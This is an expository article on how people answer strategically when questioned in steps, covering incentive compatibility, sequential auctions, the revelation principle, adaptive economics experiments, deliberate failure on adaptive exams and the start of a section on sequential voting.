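# How people answer strategically when a mechanism questions them repeatedly

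## How a series of questions becomes a game

Many procedures for finding out what people want or believe consist of a series of questions, each of which depends on earlier answers. An auctioneer calls out rising prices until one bidder remains. An experimental economist offers a subject a new pair of gambles after seeing which of the last pair the subject took. Respondents who understand such a procedure may notice that a false answer now would bring a better question or a lower price later. The questions then become a game in the economist's sense, because what each person should do depends on what the others, including the questioner, will do in reply. The theory of such games belongs mostly to mechanism design, a field between economics and computer science that studies how to choose rules for people who hold private information.

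### Queries, trees and plans

A *query* is one question to one respondent, such as "would you buy at this price?". An *elicitation mechanism* is the rules that determine which query comes next, when questioning stops, and what outcome or payment follows from the answers. A respondent's *type* is their private information, meaning their true preferences, values or beliefs. A *strategy* is a plan for answering every query that might come, after every possible history, including queries that are never asked.

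Any mechanism that asks a series of questions is a tree, with a question at each fork and an outcome at the end of each branch. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) gives an example small enough to write out. Two people, A and B, must divide two objects, say a desk by the window and a desk by the door.

- The first query goes to A: is the window desk your favourite?
  - If yes, A gets the window desk, B gets the door desk, and questioning stops.
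  - If no, the same query goes to B.
    - If yes, B gets the window desk and A the door desk.
    - If no, both want the door desk, and the rules give it to B.

In the desk example, neither A nor B gains by lying. If B is asked, B gets whichever desk B names. If A wants the door desk, answering "no" gets it whenever B prefers the window, while answering "yes" never does. B can tell from being asked that A said no. Conitzer notes in the lecture slides *Preference elicitation/iterative mechanisms* that a questioner can hide answers only to the extent that later queries don't imply them. Here the leak is harmless because B has no way to reward A for a false answer.

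### Three senses in which truth can pay

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when answering truthfully is in the respondent's interest. The term has strong, intermediate and weak senses. Here u(t; s, r) is the payoff to a respondent of type t who follows plan s while the others follow plans r, and S(t) is that type's truthful plan.

Truth is a *dominant strategy* if u(t; S(t), r) ≥ u(t; s, r) for every alternative s and every r, even if the others' plans are foolish or hostile. The standard example is the sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to A and the best rival bid is p. A's bid affects only whether A gets the item at price p. A bid of 10 wins when p is below 10 and loses when p is above 10, so no other bid can give A a better result.

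Truth is an *ex post equilibrium* if the same inequality holds whenever the others are truthful too, whatever their types turn out to be. Keeping to the right on a two-way road is also an ex post equilibrium. If the oncoming driver kept right too, a driver has no reason to regret doing so, even after learning where the other was going and how much of a hurry they were in. Keeping right isn't dominant, because it is a bad choice against someone who drives on the left.

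For truthful answering to be a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, it need only be each respondent's best plan on average, given what they believe about the others' types and given that the others answer truthfully. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with a seller, a buyer and a mediator. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer, with even odds in each case, and each trader reports a value to the mediator in confidence. Suppose the mediator arranges a sale whenever the buyer's report is higher, at the price halfway between the two reports. A seller with value $0 who reports it truthfully gets $10 or $50, on average $30. By claiming $80, the same seller gets $90 half the time and nothing otherwise, on average $45, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium.

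Myerson repairs the plan by making traders who claim to be reluctant less likely to trade. Two eager traders (values $0 and $100) still trade for certain at $50. If only one of them is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at $20 when the seller is eager and at $80 when the buyer is. The eager seller now expects ½ × 5/6 × $20 + ½ × $50 = $33.33 from honesty and ½ × 5/6 × $80 = $33.33 from lying, so honesty is a best answer, tied with lying. But it is best only on average. Against an eager buyer, lying would have brought an expected $66.67 instead of $50, so a seller who learned afterwards that the buyer was eager would regret having been honest.

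### How questioning in turn weakens truthfulness

An auctioneer can keep the second-price rule but question the bidders in turn. Suppose the item is worth 10 to A. The auctioneer first asks A whether it is worth more than 8, and B hears the answer. B then bids, and A bids last, within the range that A's first answer allows. B plans to bid 20 if A says "yes" and 1 if A says "no". If A tells the truth, B outbids A, and A gains 0. If A says "no" and then bids 8, A wins, pays 1, and gains 9. Telling the truth is therefore no longer a dominant strategy, although the item still goes to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid.

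If B instead bids truthfully, bidding what the item is worth to B regardless of what A has said, A's lie can no longer lower the price. The lie only limits A's own later bid to 8, which matters only if B's value is between 8 and 10. If B bids 9, for example, A loses an item that A could have won at a gain of 1. B can't gain by lying either, for the same reason as in the sealed auction. Truthful bidding by both is therefore an ex post equilibrium.

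Questioning bidders in turn gives the second bidder more possible plans. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) describes an auction in which values are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the second bidder hears the first bidder's value before answering. With sealed bids, the second bidder has ten possible bids. When the second bidder answers after the first, a plan must name a bid for each of the ten values the first might report, which makes 10¹⁰ plans. Some of these plans leave the first bidder worse off for answering honestly, and they can reward either understating or overstating a value. In the version in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022), the later bidders bid 9 if the first bids 10 and otherwise bid 0, so a first bidder with a value of 10 does better by overstating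 it and bidding 11.

Such plans make no sense for the person who follows them. If the item is worth 5 to B and B bids 20 against an honest A, B wins at a price of 10 and loses 5. Rubinstein and colleagues call the second bidder's plan "crazy". But in an ex post equilibrium, A has to trust that B is neither confused nor spiteful and has no stake outside this auction, whereas with a dominant strategy A doesn't need to form any view of B.

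If truth-telling is a dominant strategy when everyone reports at once, it is still an ex post equilibrium when the mechanism asks for the same information in steps. Conitzer states this rule in general form. If the others answer truthfully, any sequence of answers that fits some possible type leads to the outcome that the all-at-once mechanism would have assigned to a report of that type. Lying in steps therefore achieves nothing that a single false report could not, and no single false report leaves a person better off than the truth. The argument assumes that outcomes depend only on the types people report, not on the sequence of questions. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) has a similar result for a class of procedures in which people choose from menus of objects and pay nothing.

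A designer can sometimes recover dominance by choosing different queries. In the view of Rubinstein and colleagues, dominance fails when a later respondent both learns something about an earlier one's type and can then choose between a reply that is good for the earlier respondent and one that is bad. In one of their examples, Alice values one half of a set of items at 4 and the other half at 1, and Bob gets whichever half he says he prefers. If the auctioneer asks Alice for her favourite half, Bob might always claim whichever half she names, so she would do better to name the one she likes less. If the auctioneer asks her only how the items divide into halves, her answer doesn't reveal which half she prefers, so Bob can't react to her preference and truth is dominant again. Dobzinski and colleagues point out that a continuously rising auction for one item also preserves dominance. Rivals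 can react only to a bidder dropping out, and by then that bidder has nothing left to gain or lose.

In other settings, requiring truth to be a dominant strategy can greatly increase the amount of communication needed. Dobzinski and colleagues studied the sale of m identical units to two bidders for whom each further unit is worth no more than the last. To find the best allocation, the bidders must send a number of bits that grows like a power of log m if truth is an ex post equilibrium, but at least as fast as m log m if truth must be a dominant strategy. For a million units, log m is about 20 and m log m is about 20 million. The gap is much smaller if the seller will accept an allocation that is only close to the best.

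### Four motives that need more than one query

People can have a reason to lie even when they are questioned only once. Myerson's eager seller, facing the halfway price, lies in a single confidential report because the lie improves the terms of the sale. This wish to change the outcome is the ordinary motive. Four other motives appear only when there is more than one query.

*Steering* means answering one query untruthfully to get better ones later. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) raises the problem for laboratory experiments that adapt to the subject, who may lie to "steer subsequent questions in a profitable direction". Suppose a gamble is worth $4 to a subject, and the experimenter offers $5 for certain in its place. Subjects who take the money are offered $3 next, and those who keep the gamble are offered $7. A coin toss decides which of the two choices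 counts. A truthful subject takes the $5 and then keeps the gamble, for an average of $4.50. A subject who pretends to prefer the gamble and then takes the $7 averages $5.50. The payoff here depends on which questions the subject is asked, so the rule about ex post equilibrium does not rule out steering.

*Leakage* is what a respondent learns about others' answers from the queries, their order or published interim results. Myerson's repaired plan works only because each trader speaks to the mediator separately. If the seller hears that the buyer has admitted to a value of $100, the seller can get $66.67 by lying but only $50 by being honest, so the seller lies. Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Vote Elicitation* that even knowing just how many others the organiser has already asked can tell a voter enough to make them answer untruthfully.

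*Signalling* means using an answer to tell other respondents something, such as a threat or an offer to share. Conitzer gives an example in which two items are sold at once in rising auctions with steps of 1. Bidder 1 values the first item at 30 and the second at 20, bidder 2 has the opposite values, and both know all this. Each bids 1 on the item they like *less* and doesn't bid on the other, but is ready to bid up to full value on both if the rival bids against them. Each wins their less-preferred item for 1 and gains 19. Under open competition, each would win their preferred item at about 20 and gain only 10, so neither breaks the arrangement. The items end up with bidders who value them at 40 in total instead of 60. The example is also relevant to the "crazy" plan in the single-item auction, because the threat here is only to bid one's true values, and carrying it out leaves the bidder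 no worse off than honest competition would.

The *ratchet effect* occurs when people hold back because they expect the questioner to use a revealing answer to set worse terms later. Haupt and Hitzig cite a complaint that Texas and other states filed against Google in 2022. The states alleged that Google ran second-price auctions for advertising, which encourage truthful bids, and then used each advertiser's past bids to set a personal minimum price in later auctions. An advertiser who expects a $10 bid today to lead to a $9 minimum tomorrow has good reason to bid less today.

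If everyone submitted a single sealed report, and the questioner had fixed in advance exactly how to use it, any remaining reason to lie would be the ordinary motive rather than one of these. In practice the four motives overlap. In the second-price example, A's answer leaks to B, and A lies because of what the answer will signal.

### The revelation principle and its need for commitment

That imagined sealed report is central to the theory. According to the *revelation principle*, the outcomes of any equilibrium of any mechanism, however many queries it involves and however many lies people tell, can be reproduced by a one-step mechanism in which everyone reports their type in confidence and telling the truth is an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), and several economists independently extended it to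 Bayes–Nash equilibrium later that decade.

In the proof, a mediator does any misreporting on the respondents' behalf, so they can tell the mediator the truth. Suppose two bidders, whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, compete in a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. Now let a mediator ask each bidder for their value and submit half of it as their bid. A bidder who lies to the mediator gets a different bid from the one they would have chosen themselves, so they cannot gain. The same argument applies to a long tree of queries, because the mediator can answer them all using each person's equilibrium plan. Asking in steps therefore can't produce any outcome that sealed reports could not.

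This holds only if respondents can trust the mediator to keep their reports confidential and to follow the promised rules. The second requirement is *commitment*, the questioner's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use the answers. Commitment matters because a truthful report reveals the respondent's private information. Suppose a seller promises a price of 5 and then learns that the item is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller will want to charge 9 next time, and a buyer who foresees this will not say 10. The ratchet effect follows the same logic. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, trace the formal study of this commitment problem to work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in the late 1980s.

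Weaker versions of the principle survive. In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Bester and Strausz (2001) proved that a questioner who faces one respondent and cannot fully commit can still do best by asking directly for the type, with truth being one of the respondent's best answers. The respondent may still lie occasionally, which keeps the questioner from learning too much. In a working-paper version, *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, they indicate that the result does not carry over to several respondents. Doval and Skreta restore full truthfulness for the single respondent by putting a device between the two parties. The respondent reports honestly to the device, which sets the current terms and gives the questioner only a blurred version of the report. How much the questioner learns becomes part of the design, and the questioner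 still needs enough commitment not to interfere with the device.

### Why designers ask in steps anyway

Conitzer and Sandholm list three reasons to ask questions in steps, even if a single sealed report can do everything that a series of queries can. Working out one's own preferences takes effort, sending them takes communication, and people would rather not reveal more than they must.

Effort and communication matter most when a full report is long. A bidder who may value every combination of 30 items differently has more than a billion possible packages to report on. Tennenholtz, in *Ex-Post Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions*, concludes that the revelation principle "may be of little use" in such settings, because the one-step version of a manageable mechanism can be exponentially longer. The auctioneer can avoid most of this reporting by asking follow-up questions only about what still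 matters. Hudson and Sandholm (2002) found in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* that the share of a full report that the auctioneer needs shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

Asking bidders in steps can reveal less about them than a sealed second-price auction, where a low bidder discloses an exact value though the auctioneer only needs to know that it falls below some threshold. Information the questioner never learns can't cause a ratchet effect. But Haupt and Hitzig proved that no series of yes-or-no questions to one bidder at a time can run a second-price auction without the auctioneer learning more than necessary. The auctioneer can avoid this if it can also ask how many bidders would pay more than some amount without learning which ones.

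Steps that hide answers from the questioner may also expose them to other respondents, as A's answer reached B. Haupt and Hitzig describe an arrangement that avoids this, in which each respondent seals a full report in envelopes and the questioner opens only the parts needed to determine the outcome. Because respondents learn nothing before they answer, their incentives are the same as for a single report. But they still have to write out the full report, which covers a billion packages when 30 items are on sale.

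## Experiments and exams that choose the next question from the last answer

When a mechanism questions only one person, leakage and signalling are impossible because there are no other respondents to learn from or threaten. If the outcome also ends with the session, the person has no reason to fear worse terms next time, so only steering remains. Steering is easiest to isolate in economics experiments, where experimenters pay subjects according to their own choices and, by convention, tell them the rules truthfully beforehand.

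### A list of prices and a roll of the die

A common tool for measuring attitudes to risk is the *multiple price list*, which Hans Binswanger first used in an experiment in rural India. The subject chooses between a fixed lottery, say a coin toss that pays $8 or nothing, and each of a series of sure sums, say from $1 to $7 in $1 steps. Most people prefer the lottery to $1 and prefer $7 to the lottery, so they switch somewhere in between. The sum that a subject finds exactly as good as the lottery is their *certainty equivalent*, or switching point. A subject who switches at $3 is giving up $1 of the lottery's $4 average payoff to avoid the risk.

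Subjects' choices need to have real consequences, but paying for every choice can change what they choose. Healy's 2026 lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, illustrate this with the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he is promised the swim, choosing between a shower and a beer means choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Similarly, a subject who has just kept $90 in one task may take more risks in the next. And if a subject earns $1 for matching a partner's move in a game and another $1 for guessing that move, they can play the move they expect, guess the opposite, and collect $1 for certain.

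The usual solution is to draw one choice at random at the end of the session and carry out only that one. If the list of questions is fixed, a false answer matters only if that question is drawn, and then the subject gets the option they like less. Healy, Yaron Azrieli and Christopher Chambers proved in 2018 that answering truthfully is the best plan under this rule for anyone whose preferences satisfy *monotonicity*. This means that the person prefers one payment plan to another if it is at least as good for every possible draw and better for at least one.

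A subject may violate monotonicity by treating the whole experiment as a single gamble and giving extra weight to its worst result. In an example that Healy takes from earlier work by Holt, a coin toss pays $3 or nothing, and the subject prefers $2 to the toss and the toss to $1. The experimenter asks for a choice between the toss and $1 and another between the toss and $2, then pays for one of the two, chosen at random. Honest answers leave a one-in-four chance of getting nothing, which the subject can remove by taking the sure sum both times. Such a subject may therefore take the $1 despite preferring the toss.

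Random payment seems to distort some choices in practice. In Calford and Chakraborty (2025), *Validated RIS*, 1,003 online subjects answered a series of questions under random payment and then answered one of them again. Some knew that this last answer alone would set their pay. In two of the four decisions tested, the pattern of choices differed between the two payment rules. For one pair of lottery questions that standard theory says people should answer alike, 59% did so under random payment, against an estimated 69% after correcting for the distortion. Earlier experiments, mostly smaller, had mixed results. All the questions here were fixed in advance, so steering can't explain the distortion. If answers in an adaptive experiment look wrong, the cause may therefore be random payment rather than steering.

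### How a subject gains by posing as someone else

A full price list includes unnecessary questions, because a subject who takes $3 will presumably also take $4, $5, $6 and $7. An experimenter can ask fewer questions by raising the sum until the subject takes it, stopping there, and drawing the paid choice from the questions asked so far. Echenique and Prasad show that this gives subjects a reason to refuse sums they would otherwise take.

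Suppose a subject's true switching point is $3. Stopping there gives the subject either the lottery or $3, which are equally good. Refusing $3 and stopping at $4 gives the subject $4 one time in four and the lottery otherwise, so the subject loses nothing by holding out and may gain a dollar. Each further refusal raises the sum but lowers the chance of getting it, because the draw then includes one more question. If every dollar matters equally to the subject, the average gain over stopping at $3 is 25 cents at $4, 40 cents at $5, 50 cents at $6 and 57 cents at $7, so the best plan is to hold out to the end of the list.

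A binary search is faster. It starts in the middle of the list and halves what is left after each answer, so it needs three questions for seven sums and ten for 1,023. Echenique and Prasad work through the case of seven sums, x1 to x7, which here are $1 to $7. The example here uses the same subject as before and assumes that someone who finds two options equally good takes the sure sum.

| Question | Answering honestly (switches at $3) | Posing as someone who switches at $5 |
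|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offered $4, takes it | Offered $4, keeps the lottery |
| 2 | Offered $2, keeps the lottery | Offered $6, takes it |
| 3 | Offered $3, takes it | Offered $5, takes it |

If each choice has a one-third chance of counting, honesty is worth ⅓u(x4) + ⅔u(L), where u is the value the subject puts on a sum and L is the lottery. Posing is worth ⅓u(L) + ⅓u(x6) + ⅓u(x5). This subject values the lottery at $3, so honesty gives the equivalent of $3, $3 or $4 and posing gives $3, $5 or $6, which makes posing better whatever the subject's attitude to risk.

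Only the first answer, refusing $4, is a lie. The subject prefers both $6 and $5 to the lottery, so the next two answers are honest. All three answers are consistent with one another, but the switching point the experimenter infers from them is wrong by about $2.

Subjects can also steer towards better odds. In a popular design called *convex budgets*, the subject divides a budget between payments that depend on what happens, at prices the experimenter sets. Echenique and Prasad consider two such budgets in a row. With their payoffs multiplied by eight, and rain and dry weather as the two possible events, the experiment runs like this:

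- The subject first chooses between $8 if it rains and $8 if it stays dry. (Subjects may also split the money, but someone who cares only about the average puts it all on one side.)
- The experimenter now knows which event the subject thinks likelier, and worsens the odds on it to find out how much likelier.
  - A subject who bet on rain next chooses between $6 if it rains and $12 if it stays dry.
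  - A subject who bet on dry weather next chooses between $12 if it rains and $6 if it stays dry.

For a subject who thinks rain has a 75% chance, honest bets on rain are worth $6 and then $4.50, or $5.25 on average if each bet is equally likely to count. A false first bet on dry weather is worth only $2, but it leads to a $12 bet on rain that is worth $9, for an average of $5.50.

Let α1 be the subject's probability for dry weather and α2 the one for rain. In Echenique and Prasad's units, the expected earnings are ⅞α2 from honesty and ½(α1 + 3⁄2 α2) from lying, so lying earns more when α1/α2 exceeds ¼, which means the chance of rain is below 80%. They assume that α1/α2 is at most ½, so that an honest subject bets on rain both times. If the two events are closer to equally likely, an honest subject takes the $12 bet on dry weather in the second round, but lying still earns more. A subject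 who is 90% sure of rain averages $5.80 by lying and $6.30 by being honest, because the false first bet gives up too much. If only the second bet counted, the false first bet would lose the subject nothing, and everyone who thought rain more likely would make it.

### Remedies and what they cost

Experimenters who can predict how a subject will lie can work out the true answer. Echenique and Prasad prove this for a list of rising sums that ends when the subject switches. With suitable payment probabilities, a subject whose true switching point is one of the listed sums overstates it by exactly one step. If the list rises in $1 steps, a subject who stops at $4 has a true switching point of $3. If the true point may fall between two listed sums, the experimenter can still place it within an interval two steps wide.

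However, the chance of receiving the sure sum has to fall steeply as the sum rises, and an ordinary equal-chance draw doesn't do this. Suppose a sum x is worth x^σ to a subject, a standard formula in which σ measures tolerance for risk. With an equal-chance draw and the seven sums above, everyone whose true switching point is between $2 and $7 does best by holding out for $7, so they all give the same answers and the experimenter can't tell them apart.

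Echenique and Prasad's proof requires the chance of being paid each sum to be less than Kℓ/2M times the chance of being paid the sum before it. Here ℓ is the size of a step, K is a minimum rate at which value rises with money, and M is the difference in value between the lottery's best and worst results. With eight one-dollar steps from $0 to $8, this fraction can't be more than 1/16, so the chance of being paid $7 would be less than one in sixteen million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If every dollar matters equally to subjects, the chance only needs to fall by slightly more than half at each step. Even then, subjects would have little reason to think hard about the higher sums. The correction also relies on every subject working out the best lie, and it will give wrong results for anyone who tells the truth.

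The same correction can be combined with a binary search. Echenique and Prasad make the payment depend only on the switching point the search reaches. The subject gets that sum with the chance attached to it, and otherwise gets the lottery, so the route through the questions doesn't affect the payment. The number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Simply carrying out the last choice would not work, because any subject in the seven-sum search could refuse $4, refuse $6, and then take $7.

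Rewarding subjects with their last choice can encourage honest answers if the experimenter designs the questions for it. Suppose each subject has a favourite room temperature and likes others less the further they are from it. The experimenter offers 16 degrees against 17, then the winner against 18, and so on through the range, and finally sets the room to the overall winner. Rejecting a preferred temperature can only eliminate it, so subjects do best by answering honestly. Echenique and Prasad show that this kind of contest works for a wide class of preferences. But it needs about as many questions as there are candidates, and when the experimenter wants someone's probabilities for n events, the number of candidates grows exponentially with n.

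For probabilities they have a much faster method. It uses a *proper scoring rule*, which pays forecasters the most on average when they state the probability they really believe. They chose the spherical rule, which divides the list of stated probabilities by its length as a vector. With $10 at stake, stating an 80% chance of rain brings $9.70 if it rains and $2.43 if it doesn't. Someone who really believes 80% can expect an average of $8.25 from stating it, compared with $7.07 from stating 50% and $8.00 from stating 100%.

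Subjects never actually state a probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenter starts by treating every possible belief as a candidate.
2. In each round, the experimenter makes a random cut through the remaining candidates, picks one belief from either side, and offers the subject the two sets of payments that the scoring rule attaches to those beliefs.
3. The subject's choice shows which side of the cut their own belief is on, and the experimenter discards the other side.
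4. After the last round, the experimenter waits to see what happens and pays according to the last choice.

By the last round, both options suit beliefs very close to the one implied by the subject's earlier choices. A subject who believes 80% but has chosen as if they believed 50% is left with two payments worth about $7.07 each, and has lost more than a dollar by not acting on their real belief.

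The number of rounds grows in proportion to n^(3/2) log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)), where ε is the error the experimenter will accept and τ is the most that a subject can gain by manipulation, with high probability. Searching for each event's probability separately, with no protection against manipulation, takes questions in proportion to n log(n/ε). Protection therefore multiplies the number of questions by a factor that grows like √n log n. The theory assumes that subjects care only about their average payment, but that payment changes little near the truth. Someone who believes 80% and answers as if they believed 90% loses about 7 cents, so subjects have little financial incentive to concentrate.

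Healy recommends the simpler remedy of paying subjects as though they had answered a fixed list of questions. He illustrates the problem with three prizes, a, b and c, which the subject prefers in that order. The subject picks a favourite from all three, then a favourite from the remaining two, and receives one of these picks at random. An honest subject picks a and then b. Picking b and then a gives the same gamble if the picks are equally likely to count, and a better one if the second is more likely to count. The experimenter can fix this by drawing one of the three possible pairs of prizes at random and giving the subject whichever prize their answers rank higher.

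In the binary search, three answers are enough to fill in all seven rows of the price list, provided that the subject switches only once. The experimenter can therefore roll a die to draw one of the seven rows and pay the subject what the answers imply for that row. Posing as someone who switches at $5 now changes only the rows for $3 and $4. In both rows the subject gets the lottery instead of the money, which is equally good in the $3 row but worth less to the subject in the $4 row. The lie no longer brings better offers, because the die doesn't depend on the answers. Healy knows of only one experiment that has used this method, by the economist Ian Krajbich.

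This method is harder to apply when the answers don't settle every other question. *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design* (Imai and Camerer, 2016) describes a version by Krajbich and co-authors for such cases. The experimenters told subjects that a computer would use their answers to estimate their preferences and would then choose for them in a new question. Subjects therefore want the computer's estimates to be accurate, but they may also get an option they like less if the estimates are wrong.

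Imai and Camerer prefer to draw the paid question from all the questions the experimenter could have asked. If the subject has already answered it, that answer counts, and if not, the subject answers it now. Subjects gain nothing by steering which questions they are asked, since every possible question is equally likely to be the one that pays. The drawback is that answers given during the session usually won't affect payment. Imai and Camerer's experiment asked 20 questions out of a possible 300, so there would have been a one in fifteen chance that any of those answers counted.

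### Whether subjects actually steer

Experimenters accept these complications because adaptive questions let them learn faster. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* presents a method that begins with a model of preferences and a probability for each possible setting of the model. After each answer, a computer updates the probabilities and picks the question that should be most informative next. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

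Imai and Camerer applied the same approach to choices between earlier and later payments. They began with 175 possible combinations of patience, preference for immediate rewards and curvature of value. After five questions chosen this way, an average of 15 combinations still had a probability above 1%, compared with 28 after five questions in a fixed or random order. The fixed and random orders took ten questions to narrow the possibilities as much.

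Imai and Camerer also give reasons to think that steering is rare. Subjects have to believe that later questions depend on their answers, they have to work out which lie would help, and the gain has to be worth the trouble. A lie also leaves them worse off if the question it answers turns out to be the one that pays, and its benefit shrinks as fewer questions remain. Imai and Camerer suggest that in a ten-question experiment, steering might be worthwhile only in the first three, which would leave seven honest answers to correct the computer's estimate. They expect that the estimate would then settle on one kind of person early on and shift towards another as the subject went back to telling the truth. They saw no such pattern in their data.

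But their subjects, recruited online, made hypothetical choices for a flat fee of $3. Steering would have earned them nothing, so its absence is very little evidence about subjects who are playing for money. Steering also doesn't always produce inconsistent answers. The subject in the binary search who posed as someone switching at $5 gave three consistent answers, and a short experiment may well end before any such subject has reason to contradict the first lie.

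Agranov, Echenique (who also co-wrote the 2019 warning about steering) and Saito faced the problem with real money at stake in *I Choose For You* (2026). They tested whether people take different risks for others than for themselves, and used each subject's early answers to set the amounts in later questions. For example, someone who valued $16.50 today and $19.75 in a week equally later had to say what each of those amounts, multiplied by 1.5, would be worth to them if another person received it.

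They defend the design on three grounds. First, subjects were unlikely to notice the link, because there were 20 price lists and the amounts were transformed algebraically between lists. Second, the estimated attitudes to risk and delay resemble those in earlier studies. Third, subjects have no reason to answer untruthfully if they treat each question in isolation, as some earlier experiments suggest they do.

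The point about noticing seems to me the strongest of these, though it applies only to designs that hide the link between one answer and the next question as well as this one does.

Twenty price lists with shuffled amounts would confuse most people, and since the amounts went to someone else, subjects who cared only about their own money had little to gain from answering strategically. The results resemble those of earlier studies, which counts against a large distortion but doesn't rule out a shift of a step or two on a list. Assuming that subjects treat each question in isolation comes close to assuming the point in dispute. Agranov and colleagues also cite the 2018 theorem on random payment, but that theorem covers questions fixed in advance, and Healy, who co-wrote it, says it does not generally extend to questions based on earlier answers.

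According to Agranov and colleagues, the work on DOSE and an earlier (2012) paper on a similar method, Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD), provide evidence that gaming is quite rare. But there are few direct tests. A clean test would put the same adaptive questions to two groups, pay one group by a rule that people can exploit by steering the questions and the other by a rule they can't exploit that way, and compare the answers. Neither Imai and Camerer nor Agranov and colleagues did this. Agranov and colleagues mention drawing the paid question from the full set as a check for future work, and don't expect it to change their results.

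### Failing a question on purpose

In an exam, candidates can lie only by deliberately answering wrong. In *Optimal Adaptive Testing*, Deb and Stewart (2015) model an examiner who has a fixed number of questions and wants to pass good candidates and fail bad ones. Candidates know their own ability, which determines their chance of success on each kind of question if they try. They can freely lower that chance as far as they like, and they care only about passing. The examiner announces in advance how each question will depend on earlier results and which records will earn a pass. The model also fits job interviews, where a candidate may feign ignorance of a topic to avoid follow-up questions.

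One of Deb and Stewart's examples has three kinds of candidate, here called star, solid and weak, and three rounds of questions.

| Candidate | Share of candidates | Examiner wants to | Success on easier question | Success on harder question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 50% | pass | 100% | 20% |
| Solid | 10% | pass | 20% | 15% |
| Weak | 40% | fail | 10% | 1% |

If everyone tried their best, a good test would start with an easier question. A right answer suggests a star, so the examiner asks another easier question. If the candidate gets that right too, they must get a third easier question right to pass. If they get it wrong, they must get a harder one right. A wrong answer to the first question rules out a star, since stars never miss an easier question. The examiner then only has to tell solid candidates from weak ones, so they ask two harder questions and pass anyone who gets at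 least one right.

A solid candidate who gets the first question right passes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.16, while one who gets it wrong passes with probability 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775. The solid candidate should therefore get the first question wrong on purpose. In this case that helps the examiner, because solid candidates deserve to pass.

In another of their examples, the examiner loses because an undeserving candidate can pass more often by getting the first question wrong. Only the best candidates deserve to pass, and the weakest can never answer the first question. A right answer therefore rules out the weakest, so the examiner tries to separate the best from the merely decent by requiring two more right answers. A decent candidate gives both with probability 0.85² = 0.7225. After a wrong answer, the examiner is still mainly trying to screen out the weakest, and passing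 depends only on the final question, so the decent candidate's chance rises to 0.84.

Deb and Stewart prove that the examiner can ignore all this under two conditions. The first, *group monotonicity*, is that no bad candidate is better than any good candidate at any of the questions. The second is that one question is more informative than all the rest. Given group monotonicity, this means that for any good candidate and any bad one, a right answer to that question is at least as strong evidence that the candidate is the good one as a right answer to any other question, and a wrong answer is at least as strong evidence that the candidate is the bad one. The examiner should then ask questions of that kind every time and pass candidates who get enough of them right, and candidates should always try their best. Such a test is safe partly because the same kind of question comes next whatever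 the candidate answers, so candidates can't steer towards a different kind.

Both examples above satisfy group monotonicity, but neither has a most informative question. The easier question is better for some comparisons and the harder one for others, which is why an examiner would want to switch between them. The most informative question can also depend on where the examiner sets the passing standard. Suppose three candidates succeed on one question with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and on another with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the top two deserve to pass, the first question is more informative because of the large drop from 0.8 to 0.2. If only the top candidate does, neither question is more informative than the other, because the second is better at separating the top two.

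Asking the most informative question every time may be a mistake if a bad candidate is better at it than some good candidate. Deb and Stewart give a one-question example in which the bad candidate succeeds with probability 0.4 and the two good ones with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Given how common each type is, if candidates answered honestly, the examiner would do best to pass those who get the question wrong. But strategic candidates would all get it wrong on purpose under that rule, so the examiner does better with a less informative question on which success is weak evidence that the candidate is good.

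Strategic failure requires some variety among candidates. With one kind of good candidate and one kind of bad, and with the good one at least as able on every question, the test that is best for honest candidates is also best for strategic ones. With three kinds, an examiner may even want to encourage deliberate failure. In one example, stars always succeed on the easier question and succeed half the time on the harder one. Solid candidates succeed half the time on both, and weak ones succeed with probability 0.5 on the easier question and 0.4 on the harder. The examiner passes anyone who gets three easier questions right in a row, and also anyone who gets the first two questions wrong and then a harder one right. Stars take the first route and always pass. The others do best to fail twice on purpose and rely on the last question, so solid candidates pass with probability 0.5 and weak ones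 with probability 0.4. The best test for honest candidates would pass stars and solid candidates half the time and weak ones with probability 0.352. Only 6% of candidates are stars and 50% are weak, but the gain from passing every star still slightly outweighs the harm from passing more weak candidates.

Deb and Stewart's results are theoretical and include no data on how often real candidates fail on purpose. A candidate would have to know the test's rules in some detail, and be confident about their own ability, to see that failing was worthwhile. If there is a most informative question and group monotonicity holds, the examiner doesn't need to commit to a test in advance, because asking that question is best at every stage anyway. In other cases, the best test may include questions or verdicts that the examiner would want to change after seeing the answers, and such a test works only if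 candidates believe that the examiner won't change them.

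## Votes collected one question at a time

Committee members share a single outcome, unlike an exam candidate, whose answers affect only their own result. If the chair chooses each question based on earlier answers, a member may be able to infer from a question how colleagues have voted, and this leaked information gives the member a reason to lie.

### When a committee can stop asking

Suppose nine people choose between two candidates by majority, and the chair asks them in turn. If the first five name the same candidate, the chair can stop, because the other four can't change the result.

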